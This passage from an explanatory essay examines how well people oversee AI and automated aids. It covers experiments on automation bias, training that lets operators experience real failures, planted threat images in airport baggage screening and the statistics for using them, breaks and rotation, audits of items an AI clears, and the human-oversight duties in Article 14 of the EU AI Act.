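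Half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers did, both wrong and right. Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement, but these workers were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), and a statistical model that adjusted for other factors found no difference. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to report errors without making them worse at recognising them.

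That still does harm when a missed error is worse than a needless correction, as is usual in medicine or security. The remedy is to make disagreeing take no more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could judge the AI's output while another corrects it, though this requires more staff. The same imbalance exists with coding agents, since approving a command takes one keystroke, while a developer who refuses may have to explain what to do instead.

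The chance of a bonus had no meaningful effect. The bonus was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate 10%, so many workers may not have thought it worth pursuing. Money also can't help people detect an error they don't understand. Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. Clearer rules, or reviewers who already knew them, would probably have helped more than a larger bonus.

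People who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. The survey covered fewer than half of the workers. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so with an AI that is rarely wrong, their scepticism could cause more errors than it prevents. Beck and colleagues recommend a mix of reviewers with different attitudes.

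### Training with real failures

Training can let people experience an AI's failures instead of only hearing that they are possible. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. All of them were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they knew about the misses.

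In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Training with misses reduced omission errors: 18% of the students who had experienced misses did not notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 80% of those who had only heard about failures. It also reduced complacency, as the students who had experienced misses had looked up system readings about 19 times a minute when no alert was showing, compared with 14 for the others.

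When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to notice it. The first group had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the other group had from its special training. Such a failure is harmless in a simulator but might harm a patient in a hospital.

The benefit did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students acted on the false diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, false diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them look at the system more often when there was no alert. Training therefore needs to include each kind of failure that people need to catch.

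*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment fits that conclusion for commission errors but not for omission errors. A fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to refute it, so more checking would not have helped them.

Only 23 students took part, and the percentages for missed faults come from about ten people in each group. The test also came right after the training. Staff who see one AI failure a year might need regular refreshers, and each refresher would take time in a simulator with realistic failures. Too many failures in training could also teach people to distrust a good AI.

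### Planted test items

A planted test item is a known target that an employer inserts into the work to test whether the operator detects it. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested using such items for people monitoring radar and for industrial inspectors.

Many airports now use software that adds the X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software added one. Airports use the added images to measure detection and to counter the low-prevalence effect by making targets less rare.

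In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed data on about 1.2 million planted items and 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' scores on planted items predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that undercover testers carried through security. About 100 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This held only if the items were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them on average.

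A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a rough sorting, but an employer who sends individuals for retraining should aim for 0.8 or 0.9. Buser and colleagues found that reliability grew as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. If a 100-item test has a reliability of 0.7, an employer needs about 170 items to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

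A supervisor needs fewer planted items to answer a simpler question, such as whether a screener detects 90% of targets or only 70%. If the supervisor flags anyone who misses a certain number of these items, the binomial distribution gives the probability of flagging a 90% screener by chance, or of failing to flag a 70% one.

| Planted items | Flag a screener who misses at least | Screeners with a 90% detection rate flagged by mistake | Screeners with a 70% detection rate who escape |
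|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 4 | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 8 | 4% | 6% |
| 100 | 19 | under 1% | under 1% |

About 40 items are therefore enough to tell the two apart with roughly a 5% risk of error either way. Comparing two measured rates takes more items. To have an 80% chance of showing that detection fell from 90% to 70% after it introduced an AI, a hospital would need about 62 items from before the change and 62 from after.

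At the airport in Buser's study, 2.9% of bags had a planted item, or about one in 34. At that rate, a screener would have to inspect about 1,400 bags to see 40 planted items. If the software planted an item in only one bag in 1,000, targets would stay closer to their natural rarity, but the screener would have to inspect about 40,000 bags to see as many.

Planting can thus change the behaviour it measures. In the earlier example of an AI filter, about one cleared item in 4,950 contained a target. If the employer planted targets in 1% of the cleared items, prevalence would rise about fiftyfold, and 98% of the targets would be planted. A brief test under these conditions would probably overstate how many targets people normally find. If the planting were permanent, the score would reflect normal work, provided operators couldn't tell planted targets from real ones.

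Baggage screeners can often tell planted threat images from real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial. In another study, cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners judged about a third of the planted images to be unrealistic. A screener can score well on such images by looking for flaws in the image.

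To measure how an AI affects screeners' vigilance, an employer should plant targets that the AI doesn't flag. If the software draws a frame around a planted bomb, detecting it may show only that the screener checks framed areas. The employer must also count false alarms, because a screener who stopped every bag would detect every planted item.

Planted items take up staff time, since screeners must inspect the bag again after the software removes the false image. In a hospital, staff would also have to keep invented tumours out of patients' records. Buser's results support planting as a way to measure detection, but they don't show that it improves detection, because every screener in the study worked with planted items.

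### Breaks and rotation

Breaks target the vigilance decrement. The half-minute breaks that helped in Jenkins's experiment take up about a tenth of the working time.

The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. The evidence behind that limit is thin. According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over a session. Many airports would find longer sessions more practical, but in laboratory tasks much of the decline in performance comes within the first 15 minutes, so a 20-minute limit might come too late to prevent it.

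Rotation takes up less working time than rest because people do other useful work between turns at monitoring. The screeners in Buser's study moved among four positions at the checkpoint, usually about every 20 minutes. A ward with one nurse at night can't rotate staff, and a developer who supervises a coding agent usually has nobody to swap with. Breaks are also unlikely to help people who trust an AI too much, since they can be complacent from the start of a shift.

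### Leaving routine cases to the AI

If people respond badly to an AI's suggestions, an employer can let the AI make some of the decisions. This reduces the number of alerts and makes targets more common among the items people still see, so it can counter alarm fatigue and the low-prevalence effect.

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) recommend that airport staff always search a bag further when software flags it, for example by hand or with a test for traces of explosives. They tested 100 professional screeners with simulated software that flagged 75% of bombs and 9% of harmless bags. When electronic devices stayed inside the bags, which made the images harder to read, screeners dismissed many alarms and missed many bombs. Screeners also missed most of the bombs that the software hadn't flagged.

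Suppose screeners act on 70% of correct alarms and find 20% of the unflagged bombs. They would stop about 58 of every 100 bombs. If staff searched every flagged bag and always found any bomb inside, that number would rise to 80. But at a false-alarm rate of 9%, they would also search about 900 of every 10,000 harmless bags.

The AI can also clear items that it considers safe. In one version of the subway experiment, the software hid the "safe" images, and participants were most willing to rely on it when the detector was 90% accurate. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI reduced radiologists' work by letting many mammograms be read once instead of twice. Coding agents with an automated classifier go further and run most actions without asking for approval. The Swedish trial is the best test of sharing work like this, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so it doesn't show what happens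 when no one checks the items the AI clears.

Nobody finds the AI's misses unless someone checks the items it cleared, and a random audit of those items can reveal whether misses are becoming more common. If one in 4,950 cleared items is a missed target, an audit of 1,000 items a week would include about one miss every five weeks. If a new scanner made misses ten times as common, the audit would include about two a week, and the change would soon be obvious. This is an example of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people monitor an AI's behaviour over many cases instead of correcting single outputs. But targets are as rare for auditors as for everyone else, so auditors may miss many of them and need planted items too.

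### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

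These duties have not started yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Knowing that AI can fail is a weak safeguard on its own. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people knew roughly how often the AI was wrong and still followed its errors. In Bahner and colleagues' study, most students who had only heard about failures overlooked the first one. Developers who had heard of security problems with AI agents reported no closer review than those who hadn't. People can know about automation bias without recognising it in a particular case, and even if they recognise it, they may have no time to check.

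Vicente and Matute point out that the EU AI Act doesn't specify what adequate supervision consists of or which skills an overseer needs. Romeo and Conti add that it doesn't deal adequately with automation bias. Article 14 does require that overseers be able to reject the AI's output as well as be aware of this bias, but that ability is of little use to someone who can't tell that the output is wrong.

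Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A hospital could do this by measuring how often its staff catch the AI's errors, using planted items or the Ohio State method of reporting results separately for cases where the AI does badly. This would cost far more than a warning on the screen, but it would show when overseers can't do the job. Gaube and colleagues consider that situation a serious danger because people may then be responsible for preventing harm they have no means to prevent.
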